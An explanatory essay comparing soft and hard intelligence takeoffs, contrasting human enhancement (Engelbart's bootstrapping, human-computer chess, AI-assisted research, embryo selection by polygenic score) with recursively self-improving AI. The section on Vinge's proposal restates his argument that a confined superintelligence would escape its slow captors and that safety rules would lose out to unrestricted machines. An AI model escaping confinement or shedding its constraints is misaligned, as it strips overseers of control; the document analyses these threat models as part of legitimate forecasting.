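# Soft and hard takeoff: enhanced humans compared with self-improving AI that commands nanotechnology

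## The two scenarios and how takeoff speed is measured

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive change and older models of the future stop working. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. A hard takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks and gives little warning. Which kind people expect tends to depend on what they imagine getting smarter, usually enhanced humans or a self-improving AI that commands nanotechnology.

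In one scenario, people raise their own intelligence step by step through intelligence amplification, which means using tools, interfaces or biology to make people more capable thinkers. Parents might choose among embryos by polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Laboratories might go further with iterated embryo selection, a proposed method of breeding several generations of embryos in the lab and keeping the best-scoring each time. Other people might get brain implants, or live on as whole-brain emulations (uploads), which are working computer simulations of particular people's brains. Each improved group then helps to improve the next. Because children take decades to grow up and implants need surgery and trials, this scenario is usually expected to lead to a soft takeoff.

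In the other scenario, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, rebuilds itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term seed AI for a system built to understand and improve its own design. Its self-improvement is recursive because each gain in ability helps produce the next. Within hours or weeks it becomes a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It also gains molecular nanotechnology, proposed machinery that would build products, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Nanotechnology is one example of what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, any means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale, and his 2001 version of the scenario assumes that the AI gets it. The outcome for everyone else depends on alignment, the work of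 making a powerful mind pursue aims that people would endorse.

### Good's argument

Both scenarios are older than the word "takeoff". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than had ever occurred in any science. If machines turned out to have a ceiling, Good wrote, the main hope would lie in "specially bred men and women". Good thought there was probably no such ceiling, and that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses worked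 on the problem.

The version that people still cite appeared three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

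This argument includes no timescale. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated it as a chain of numbered premises and found that it depends mostly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if, for example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yielded only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 percent above the starting point, with no explosion. Smarter systems might also not be much better at design. Economists have since tried to measure the same thing, which they call returns to research.

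Nothing in Good's reasoning requires the designer to be a computer. It applies to any mind that can make a better mind.

### Vinge's four routes

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made that breadth explicit by listing four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a superhuman entity;
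- interfaces between people and computers so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological science that improves the natural human intellect.

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence (computers, networks and interfaces) depend on better hardware, while the fourth, biology, does not. Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement in hardware to predict that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought that amplifying people was probably easier than building pure AI, but he did not estimate a separate speed for each route. He expected the Singularity to run faster than any earlier technical revolution, whichever route led to it.

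### Competing definitions of soft and hard

Later sources put numbers on takeoff speed, but the numbers differ. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished soft from hard takeoffs by the length of the transition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, describes them. The forum LessWrong has its own reference entry. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018.

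| Author | What the clock measures | Soft or slow | In between | Hard or fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | The whole transition through the Singularity | Years | | Perhaps under 100 hours |
| Bostrom | Human-level machine to superintelligence | Decades or centuries | Months or years | Minutes to days |
| LessWrong | AGI at a threshold, often human level, to superintelligence | Years or decades | | Minutes, days or months |
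| Christiano | Growth of world output | Output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one | | No four-year doubling comes first |

A takeoff of three years is soft by Vinge's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. A takeoff of four months is hard by LessWrong's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and it falls between Vinge's two categories. Two people can therefore agree about what will happen but disagree about whether to call it hard.

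Christiano's test causes the most confusion. Doubling world output in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades. Doubling it in one year means growth of 100 percent. So the "slow" takeoff begins with the world economy growing at about six times its recent rate, and then growth speeds up. According to a note in the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether weaker AI transforms the world first, and whether a single project then leaps ahead of everybody else.

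The test measures how abruptly growth accelerates rather than how fast it is. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied it to estimates of historical world output, looking for any period in which output doubled without having previously doubled in a period four times as long. It found one clear case and one probable one. In the clear case, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, so the test does not count even this thousand-year doubling as slow. The probable case falls between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse.

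Progress can also be continuous and still fast. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy measured takeoff differently, as the time between AI that can perform 20 percent of tasks and AI that can perform all of them, and its median estimate was three years. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which changes little from one millimetre to the next but is too steep to ski down safely.

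Economic growth can also lag behind machine ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that rapid gains could occur inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves gradually but drives only a small part of output until it is close to transforming everything. Growth figures would then jump after technologists had seen years of steady progress. For questions of control, the time from human-level ability to superintelligence is the better measure, because growth figures may show the change too late for anyone to act.

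### Who improves, and how fast

The route to takeoff and its speed can vary separately, but the usual contrast pairs enhanced humans with a slow takeoff and machines with a fast one. LessWrong's entry, for example, lists whole-brain emulation and biological enhancement among the ways to get a soft takeoff.

An AI could be slow for several reasons. Vinge's 1993 essay mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain, which would be "literally slow". LessWrong's entry describes an AGI whose learning method demands too much of its hardware, or one that learns from events in the world and has to wait for them to happen. For example, an AI that improves crops must wait for harvests however quickly it thinks. One position that Sarma and colleagues review is that a decade or more separates AI that can fully automate research from real superintelligence,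 because algorithms yield diminishing returns or because hardware, data and theory limit progress.

Enhanced human minds could also be fast if they no longer ran on biological brains. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and gave a millionfold speedup as an example. At that rate an upload would live through a year in about 32 seconds, and through a 25-year human generation in 13 minutes. But Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed, through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would produce any human insight. Chalmers similarly argues that, beyond a certain accuracy, emulating a brain better does not make it more intelligent, so uploading would need some further technique to produce more than faster human minds.

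The case for a slow takeoff is stronger for minds that stay biological. Chalmers expects the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the architecture of the brain, to limit them, and so treats brain enhancement as at best the first stage of an explosion. Bostrom's framework, which leads to a similar conclusion, sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort applied divided by the resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. According to the reading-group summary, genetic enhancement should get easier as methods improve and then harder as the good options run out, but the time people take to mature, which more effort does not shorten, limits the pace throughout.

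Mixed cases are also possible, and Good described one in 1962. If people bred for genius removed the limit on machine intelligence, a takeoff that had been under way for generations in humans could finish within days on computers.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

An improvement cycle is one round in which a mind or group of minds produces a more capable successor. How long a takeoff lasts depends on the length of the first cycle and, much more, on whether later cycles get shorter.

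The best-known illustration comes from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and Chalmers quotes: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective years are years as the designers experience them. Suppose AIs as able as human designers take over the design of computers, and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, then three months, and so on:

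2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings the machines run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings must fit into the last day and a half.

If people improve their children instead, and each generation always takes 25 years, four cycles take a century and the total time never converges. The first improved children would still be too young for school when the machines in Yudkowsky's series reach their limit.

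The machine result depends on several assumptions, and small changes to them have large effects:

- **Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking.** If every doubling needs twice as much thought as the one before, the added difficulty cancels the added speed and each doubling takes two calendar years, for ever.
- **Faster thinking shortens the whole cycle.** Suppose six months of each cycle go on building and testing chips, which nobody can hurry. Ten doublings then take about eight years, and no later doubling takes less than six months.
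- **The AIs do all the work that human designers did, equally well.** Any task left to people continues at human speed.
- **Physics allows it.** As Chalmers notes, finite energy alone rules out infinite speed, though human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits.

Takeoff speed depends most on how long each cycle takes relative to the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If each took 90 percent as long, the total would be 20 years, and the same self-improving machine would produce a soft takeoff.

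The economist Robin Hanson objected to the argument almost at once, writing on a mailing list in 1996 that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step. Yudkowsky replied that recursive doubling of computer power could outrun any task, however its difficulty scaled. Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the doubling itself needed a more detailed argument. Hanson had the stronger argument, and Yudkowsky (1998) later described the passage as an introduction to positive feedback and "not a technical argument", and agreed that nothing justified continuing the doubling forever. But Yudkowsky did not conclude that takeoff would be slower, because the calculation also left out nanotechnology and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

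What survives is a way of comparing cases that look very different, from embryo selection to AI research. It comes down to four questions:

1. **What improves?** It may be a person, a population, a computer program, or only the speed at which an existing mind runs.
2. **How long does one cycle take?** The answer has to include growing up, manufacture and testing, and whether later cycles get shorter.
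3. **What limits it?** Biology, hardware, experiments and the rising difficulty of the problem can each set the pace.
4. **Who can stop it?** Vinge compared the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them. In Yudkowsky's series, a government that first reacts when the machines run at eight times their original speed has six months left. One that is watching the first generation of enhanced children has decades, but it still needs the legal or practical power to halt the work.

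## Vinge's proposal: a soft takeoff through people working with computers

If a self-improving machine could advance too quickly for any institution to stop it, people could try to become more capable before it arrives. Vinge argued for this in a September 2005 talk at the Accelerating Change conference. He saw many reasons for hope about the Singularity if it came as a soft takeoff. He found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard takeoff, because it would be more like a natural disaster than a social change and might be beyond any rational planning. He suggested that a hard takeoff could begin as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, or at the climax of an arms race.

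Vinge said there were very good arguments that government bans on the research would be futile. He had given the main one in his 1993 essay, which argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The essay also rejects two other safeguards, locking the machine up and building rules into its mind. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years, which would seem like a minute or two to the captors. As for built-in rules, Vinge thought that any strict enough to work would make the machine less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

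The remaining option was intelligence amplification. According to the 2005 talk, thousands of researchers were already working on it, including many who never thought about the Singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events move towards a runaway. Together with the Internet, it might also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow developments and offer sound advice.

Vinge presented all this as a way of trying for a soft takeoff, but he conceded that helping researchers keep up "might not slow the transition". He hoped it would at least allow some thought and control during the transition. The proposal is therefore more about who understands and steers a takeoff than about how long it lasts. Even a fast takeoff might go well if the people watching it could follow it, so the proposal depends on whether people who work with ever better machines stay able to do so.

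### The easier road

In 1993, Vinge argued that amplification should be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. Amplification could start from what people already have, while pure AI would require working out what people are and then building all of it into machines. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

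Vinge also thought that amplification was under way without anyone calling it that, since every improvement in finding and sharing information adds something to natural intelligence. His essay lists projects that would push it further on purpose:

- programs and displays that let a person's intuition guide a computer's search through problems usually left to machines;
- art that combines computer graphics with human taste;
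- human-computer teams at chess tournaments;
- interfaces that free people from sitting in front of a computer;
- decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user;
- local networks that make a group more effective than its members, with something like rules of order for the combined group;
- the Internet itself, which Vinge considered the fastest-moving item on the list and vastly underestimated.

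Vinge also proposed more speculative work on direct links between brains and computers. Much of the rest of his proposal now looks ordinary. Billions of people carry the untethered interface in their pockets, but they aren't regarded as superhuman. Vinge predicted the technology well, but it has been much harder to show that better access to information leads to greater intelligence.

Vinge was also less confident about the safety of amplification than about its feasibility. He wrote that he had hoped the discussion would yield some clearly safer approaches, but he was sure only that amplification might give people more options.

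### The objection from Mike Gannis

One reason for that caution was human nature. In the 2005 talk, Vinge credits the objection to his friend Mike Gannis. Evolution has left people with "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains, which may now be suicidal. A machine designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed with everything except the choice of Gannis. He had made much the same point in 1993, when he warned that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite".

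Vinge proposed two ways to reduce the danger. The first was for governments and universities to strongly encourage public research on amplification, since nobody can ban secret military research on it. The second was for as many people as possible to benefit from the results. He argued that wide access was fair and also a way to gain wisdom, because humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom that technology can draw on bit by bit.

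Neither remedy changes the drives that worried Gannis. A million amplified people would be as jealous and aggressive as a dozen, though having to reckon with all the others would offer some protection. The other half of the objection is weaker than it sounds, because a mind built from scratch might lack inherited aggression but would also lack inherited sympathy, and the argument includes no replacement for it. Current AI systems are also not built from scratch in Gannis's sense, because they learn from human writing. A similar dispute has since arisen over whether to trust genetically enhanced people more than machines.

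### Engelbart's attempt to bootstrap

In 1962, long before Vinge's essay, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, published a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He reasoned that the state of technology limits how well people can handle information, which in turn limits how well they can develop new technology. Better tools for handling information should therefore help people build still better tools, a process Engelbart called bootstrapping. His laboratory tried this with its own staff, who wrote the software and used it for their daily work so that each improvement would speed up the next.

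By the mid-1960s the laboratory was doing its work on its own system. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, who saw a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing years before most people had heard of them.

Forty years later, Hanson used Engelbart's laboratory as evidence in a 2008 blog debate about AI, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses a set of tools to improve those same tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would make an investor believe such a plan. He argued that Engelbart had come closest to carrying it out, although Engelbart never spoke of taking over the world. Engelbart had seen early that computers were the most powerful invention of the century, knew in detail what the tools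 would look like, and led a skilled team for years.

Engelbart's team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his staff dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to do better.

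Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead, but for a different reason: he thought the tools did not help with the hard part of the work. A writer might expect to become 20 percent more productive by giving up the typewriter, but if the writer has overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 percent. The hard part is finding good ideas and good sentences, which happens in parts of the brain that a computer mouse cannot affect. A 50 percent boost that leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent gives a total gain of about 67 percent before improvement stops.

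A laboratory's small size also limits how much it can speed up overall progress. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress it depends on, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by half a percent. Yudkowsky said this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the thinking done outside the laboratory.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge had considered a similar limit that might prevent the Singularity. Software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computer power would then add the same amount of usefulness, so even exponential progress in chips would produce only steady gains. Eventually the software would be too weak to help design radically better chips, and the cycle of improvement would stop.

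Engelbart's story is partly encouraging for Vinge's proposal. The loop did work, but across the whole economy and over decades. Engineers need the present generation of chips to design the next, and millions of people have contributed to the process. Every cycle still required human labour, which kept the pace down. This is the kind of soft takeoff Vinge wanted, if it counts as a takeoff at all, but it lasts only while people still do the difficult thinking.

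### Chess teams

Chess players tested Vinge's idea of human-computer teams over a long period. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost everyone, Vinge asked how a person could use that power "to get something even better". Garry Kasparov, who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997 while world champion, set up the first event for such teams in León, Spain, in June 1998. He and Veselin Topalov each had an hour per game and a computer to check their ideas. They drew the match 3–3.

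From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first ahead of grandmasters, apparently because they were better at managing their programs. Their win was often cited to argue that people would stay useful however good machines became.

It is less certain that the teams played better than programs alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study that used the 2013 program Stockfish 4 to evaluate moves, compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. Stockfish was also at a disadvantage, since it rarely spent more than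 20 seconds on a move that the players had considered for longer. The teams were therefore at least competitive with the best programs of their day, and perhaps better, but the advantage depends on the measure.

Human-computer teams did not keep their advantage in chess. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a computer engine finished first and the best human-computer team finished third. Kasparov still said that year that a team with the right operator could beat the top machines.

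In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use computers. As the programs improved, wins became rare at the top level. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner once won the world title with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The player who wrote that account won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when programs on sale to the public were still too weak to matter much. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. All ten wins came about because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event. Ten players shared the title.

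The humans may still have contributed something in all those drawn games. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case even a brilliant contribution would not change the score. Scientific research has no such ceiling, so people might keep contributing there for longer. In chess, though, skill at working with a machine, which had decided the 2005 tournament, no longer separated the best players.

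### Trials of people working with AI

Outside chess, the most thorough summary of the older evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024). It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together usually improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made things worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, but they supplied only about a tenth of the results.

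A team of a person and a computer can do worse than one of its members alone because the person has to know when to overrule the machine. If a doctor overrules an AI in 20 cases and is right in 8 of them, but the AI would have been right in 11, the team makes three more errors than the AI alone. Overruling helps only if people are more accurate than the machine in the cases where they disagree with it, and this gets harder as the machine improves.

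Nearly all the systems in those experiments are now obsolete, but two later randomised trials used chatbots, and their results look similar. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases that required decisions about treatment. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but not measurably higher than GPT-4 by itself.

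Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a similar test with 1,298 members of the British public, who read a scenario about a patient and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using those chatbots did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Some of the chatbot users left out important details when they described the symptoms.

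Vinge's second remedy, wide access, gives everyone the same tool, but experts got much more out of it than the public did. Chatbots have improved a great deal since these trials, and a newer one might ask for the missing details. But it would also score higher on its own, so the person would have even less to add.

### Keeping up by checking

Mathematics and theoretical computer science changed faster than chess. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described going back and forth with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a proof, as if with a graduate student, and correcting its mistakes. In a passage that Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Aaronson says that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper of good quality, but could help experts get unstuck. This was close to Vinge's proposal, in which a person is in charge and a machine extends what that person can do.

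By November 2026 long-standing problems were "dropping like flies", as Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, and he could no longer write about each one. On November 23 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Earlier methods either took time proportional to the size of the network but relied on random choices, or avoided random choices but took very slightly longer. The new algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices.

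The three researchers credit the main ideas entirely to an AI, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". According to the statement that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the same problem.

People and AI divided the work differently in other papers from that month. For *Space-Optimal Algorithms for Spanning Forests in Dynamic Streams at Every Confidence Level* (2026), people developed the main proofs, and AI helped organise them and fill in parts of some. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the ideas behind two theorems came from discussions between the researchers and a chatbot, and the researchers then checked everything.

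The statement in *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) is the most detailed. The paper is about splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight. Before using AI, the researcher had a proof for one special case, a network in which every point links directly to every other. GPT-6 Astra extended the result to all networks. After talking with a colleague, the researcher also suspected that a new method could be based on an existing algorithm, and asked the AI to try it. The AI quickly wrote up one part of the proof and identified the remaining obstacle. The researcher used one AI to do most of the work of writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and another to review it.

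These are the researchers' own accounts, and none of the researchers measured how much time AI saved. But the accounts do show people choosing the problem, suggesting a direction, supplying a first case, or checking what the AI returns. A person who chooses the problem and the direction still steers the work, while someone who only checks can reject a false result but has little say over which results arrive.

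People can also be sure that a proof is correct before they understand why the result is true. On the same day as the spanning-tree paper, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP≠VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computing with algebraic formulas, along with computer-checkable versions. Aaronson, who had written a survey that covers the problem, could outline the methods only "from what little I understand so far". He thought there was probably a way to explain how the proofs get around a known barrier, but he could not yet explain it himself.

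Human checking also limits the speed of a takeoff. If checking takes a fifth of the time in a research project, and AI cuts the time for everything else to zero, the project can go at most five times as fast. So a rule that people must check each step would keep every improvement cycle at something like a human pace, just as the time enhanced children need to grow up would. Lean removes much of that limit in mathematics, where people mainly need to confirm that the computer has checked the statement they care about. Most other decisions have no equivalent of Lean, and the medical trials give little reason to think that people will reliably know when to overrule a machine that outperforms them.

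Engelbart's tools left the difficult thinking to people, which kept his loop slow. The AI behind the spanning-tree paper did the difficult thinking itself, which weakens Hanson's comparison and favours Yudkowsky's explanation of why Engelbart's team never pulled ahead. It also creates a problem for Vinge, because amplification keeps people in control only while they insist on taking part in each cycle, even when they are the slowest part of it. Vinge argues against bans on the grounds that anyone who gives up an advantage hands it to somebody else, and that argument applies equally to a laboratory that waits for its people to catch up.

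## Raising intelligence by embryo selection and gene editing

Unlike better tools, genetic methods could change the brain itself, though mostly in people who have not been born yet. Parents can already pay to choose among their embryos by polygenic score, which is the weakest of these methods. Stronger methods might raise intelligence far more, but they need biology that nobody has made work in humans. With any method that acts on embryos, the children take about twenty years to become adults.

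### How a score ranks embryos

To build a polygenic score for intelligence, researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. For each genetic variant, they check whether carriers do better or worse on the tests. This is called a genome-wide association study, and nearly all the effects found this way are tiny. To score a new person, researchers multiply the number of copies the person has of each variant by that variant's estimated effect and add up the results, which doesn't require knowing what any of the variants does in the brain.

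A fertility clinic can calculate the same sum for embryos. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos to choose from. A laboratory takes a few cells from each one, reads the DNA and works out the score. The clinic transfers the top-scoring embryo first and works down the list if no birth follows.

The average gain over choosing at random is:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution × standard deviation of the score among siblings

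The expected maximum measures how far the best of *n* embryos is likely to be above the average. The standard deviation measures how much one couple's embryos differ. The variance among full siblings is about half that among unrelated people, and IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. A score that explains a share *r*² of the variance in IQ therefore has a standard deviation among siblings of 15 × √(*r*²/2).

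Suppose a score explains half of all differences in IQ. Its standard deviation among siblings is then 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points. The best of 10 draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 lies 2.51 above it:

- 10 embryos: 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points
- 100 embryos: 2.51 × 7.5 = 18.8 IQ points

Selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds only 7 IQ points. Each additional embryo is less likely to beat all the earlier ones, with the chance falling from 1 in 11 for the eleventh to 1 in 101 for the hundred-and-first. An embryo that does beat the others also usually wins by less. Improving the polygenic score helps more, since the gain rises with the square root of the variance the score explains. A score that explains four times as much variance doubles the gain from any number of embryos.

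### Shulman and Bostrom's table

Those two results come from the best-known estimate of what selection could do, a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom called *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. Their table runs from a choice between two embryos to ten generations of selection:

| What the parents or laboratory choose | Average gain in IQ |
|---|---|
| The better of 2 embryos | 4.2 points |
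| The best of 10 | 11.5 points |
| The best of 100 | 18.8 points |
| The best of 1,000 | 24.3 points |
| The best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | under 65 points |
| The best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | under 130 points |
| Every common variant set to its best version | under 300 points |

The table assumes that all the common variants that affect intelligence are known. It also assumes that their effects simply add up, that they account for about half the differences in intelligence between people, and that embryos' predicted IQs follow a bell curve. The last three rows are upper limits, because returns diminish as selection uses up the variation.

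Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection on its own, as in the single-generation rows, would probably have significant but not drastic effects over the next 50 years. This comes from the abstract in *New Paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow.

### A real score gives much less

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, repeated the exercise with a real polygenic score. The score was built from data on 234,569 people and explained 4.3 percent of the variation in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. They then simulated embryos by pairing the men's genomes at random and shuffling the DNA as reproduction does. The best of 10 embryos came out about 3 IQ points above average, and the best of 5, a typical number for one round of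 IVF, about 2.5 points above.

The formula gives almost the same answer. With 4.3 percent of the variance explained, the standard deviation among siblings is 2.2 points and the best of 10 embryos should gain 3.4. So the two papers agree about how selection works, and their results differ because one assumes a score that explains 50 percent of the variance while the other used a score that explained 4.3 percent.

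Karavani and colleagues also differ from Shulman and Bostrom on very large numbers of embryos. They put the gain from 1,000 embryos at only about 1.7 times the gain from 10, because they use an approximation in which the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. The exact expected maxima give a ratio of 2.1, as does Shulman and Bostrom's table.

A family that selects an embryo cannot count on the average gain. Karavani and colleagues generously assumed that the score explains 15 percent of the variance in IQ and that average parents choose among 10 embryos. The child's expected IQ is then 106, but the 95 percent range runs from 88 to 125, and the child has about a one in four chance of falling below 100. They also tested a score for height, which is much easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Science News' *Why screening DNA for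 ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

Some embryos also do not survive freezing, some fail to implant and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. The essayist Gwern modeled these losses in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using records from two groups of IVF patients. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, the gain fell from about 3 IQ points for a choice among 10 embryos with no losses to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other.

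### What companies offer

Several companies already sell polygenic embryo selection, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus (Live Science, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that some parents, many of them in the technology industry, were paying up to $50,000 for genetic testing that included IQ, according to a UC Davis magazine article. The essay *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that the service from Herasight (formerly Heliospect) adds 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mainly on how many embryos the parents have to choose from.

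Tests between siblings are the main way to judge whether such numbers are credible. A score can predict well among strangers because it picks up ancestry, or the parents' genes and therefore the kind of home they provide. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, written by members of Karavani's team, points out that siblings share their ancestry and parents, so neither signal helps to tell one embryo from another. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* makes the same point about the companies, which sell comparisons within one family.

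The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a sceptical estimate. It cites a large sibling study in which common genetic variants explain at most 14 percent of differences in IQ after controlling for family background. Even a perfect polygenic score based on these variants would then add about 6 IQ points when choosing among 10 embryos.

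One company's newer score comes close to that limit. Its researchers trained the score on UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers, and tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs excluded from the training data. Between siblings, the score had a standardised effect of 0.355 on a short reasoning test, equivalent to explaining 12.6 percent of the variance. But the test has only 13 questions, and people who retake it often get a different result. After correcting for that noise and adding a smaller sample of American children, the researchers estimated the effect on underlying ability at about 0.45, or 20 percent of the variance.

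| Score | Variance explained | Gain from 10 embryos | Gain from 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 4.3% | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Newer commercial score, siblings | 12.6% | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| The Infinitesimal's upper limit | 14% | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Newer commercial score, corrected for test noise | 20% | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 50% | 11.5 | 18.8 |

*The gains are in IQ points and come from the formula above, with no losses during IVF.*

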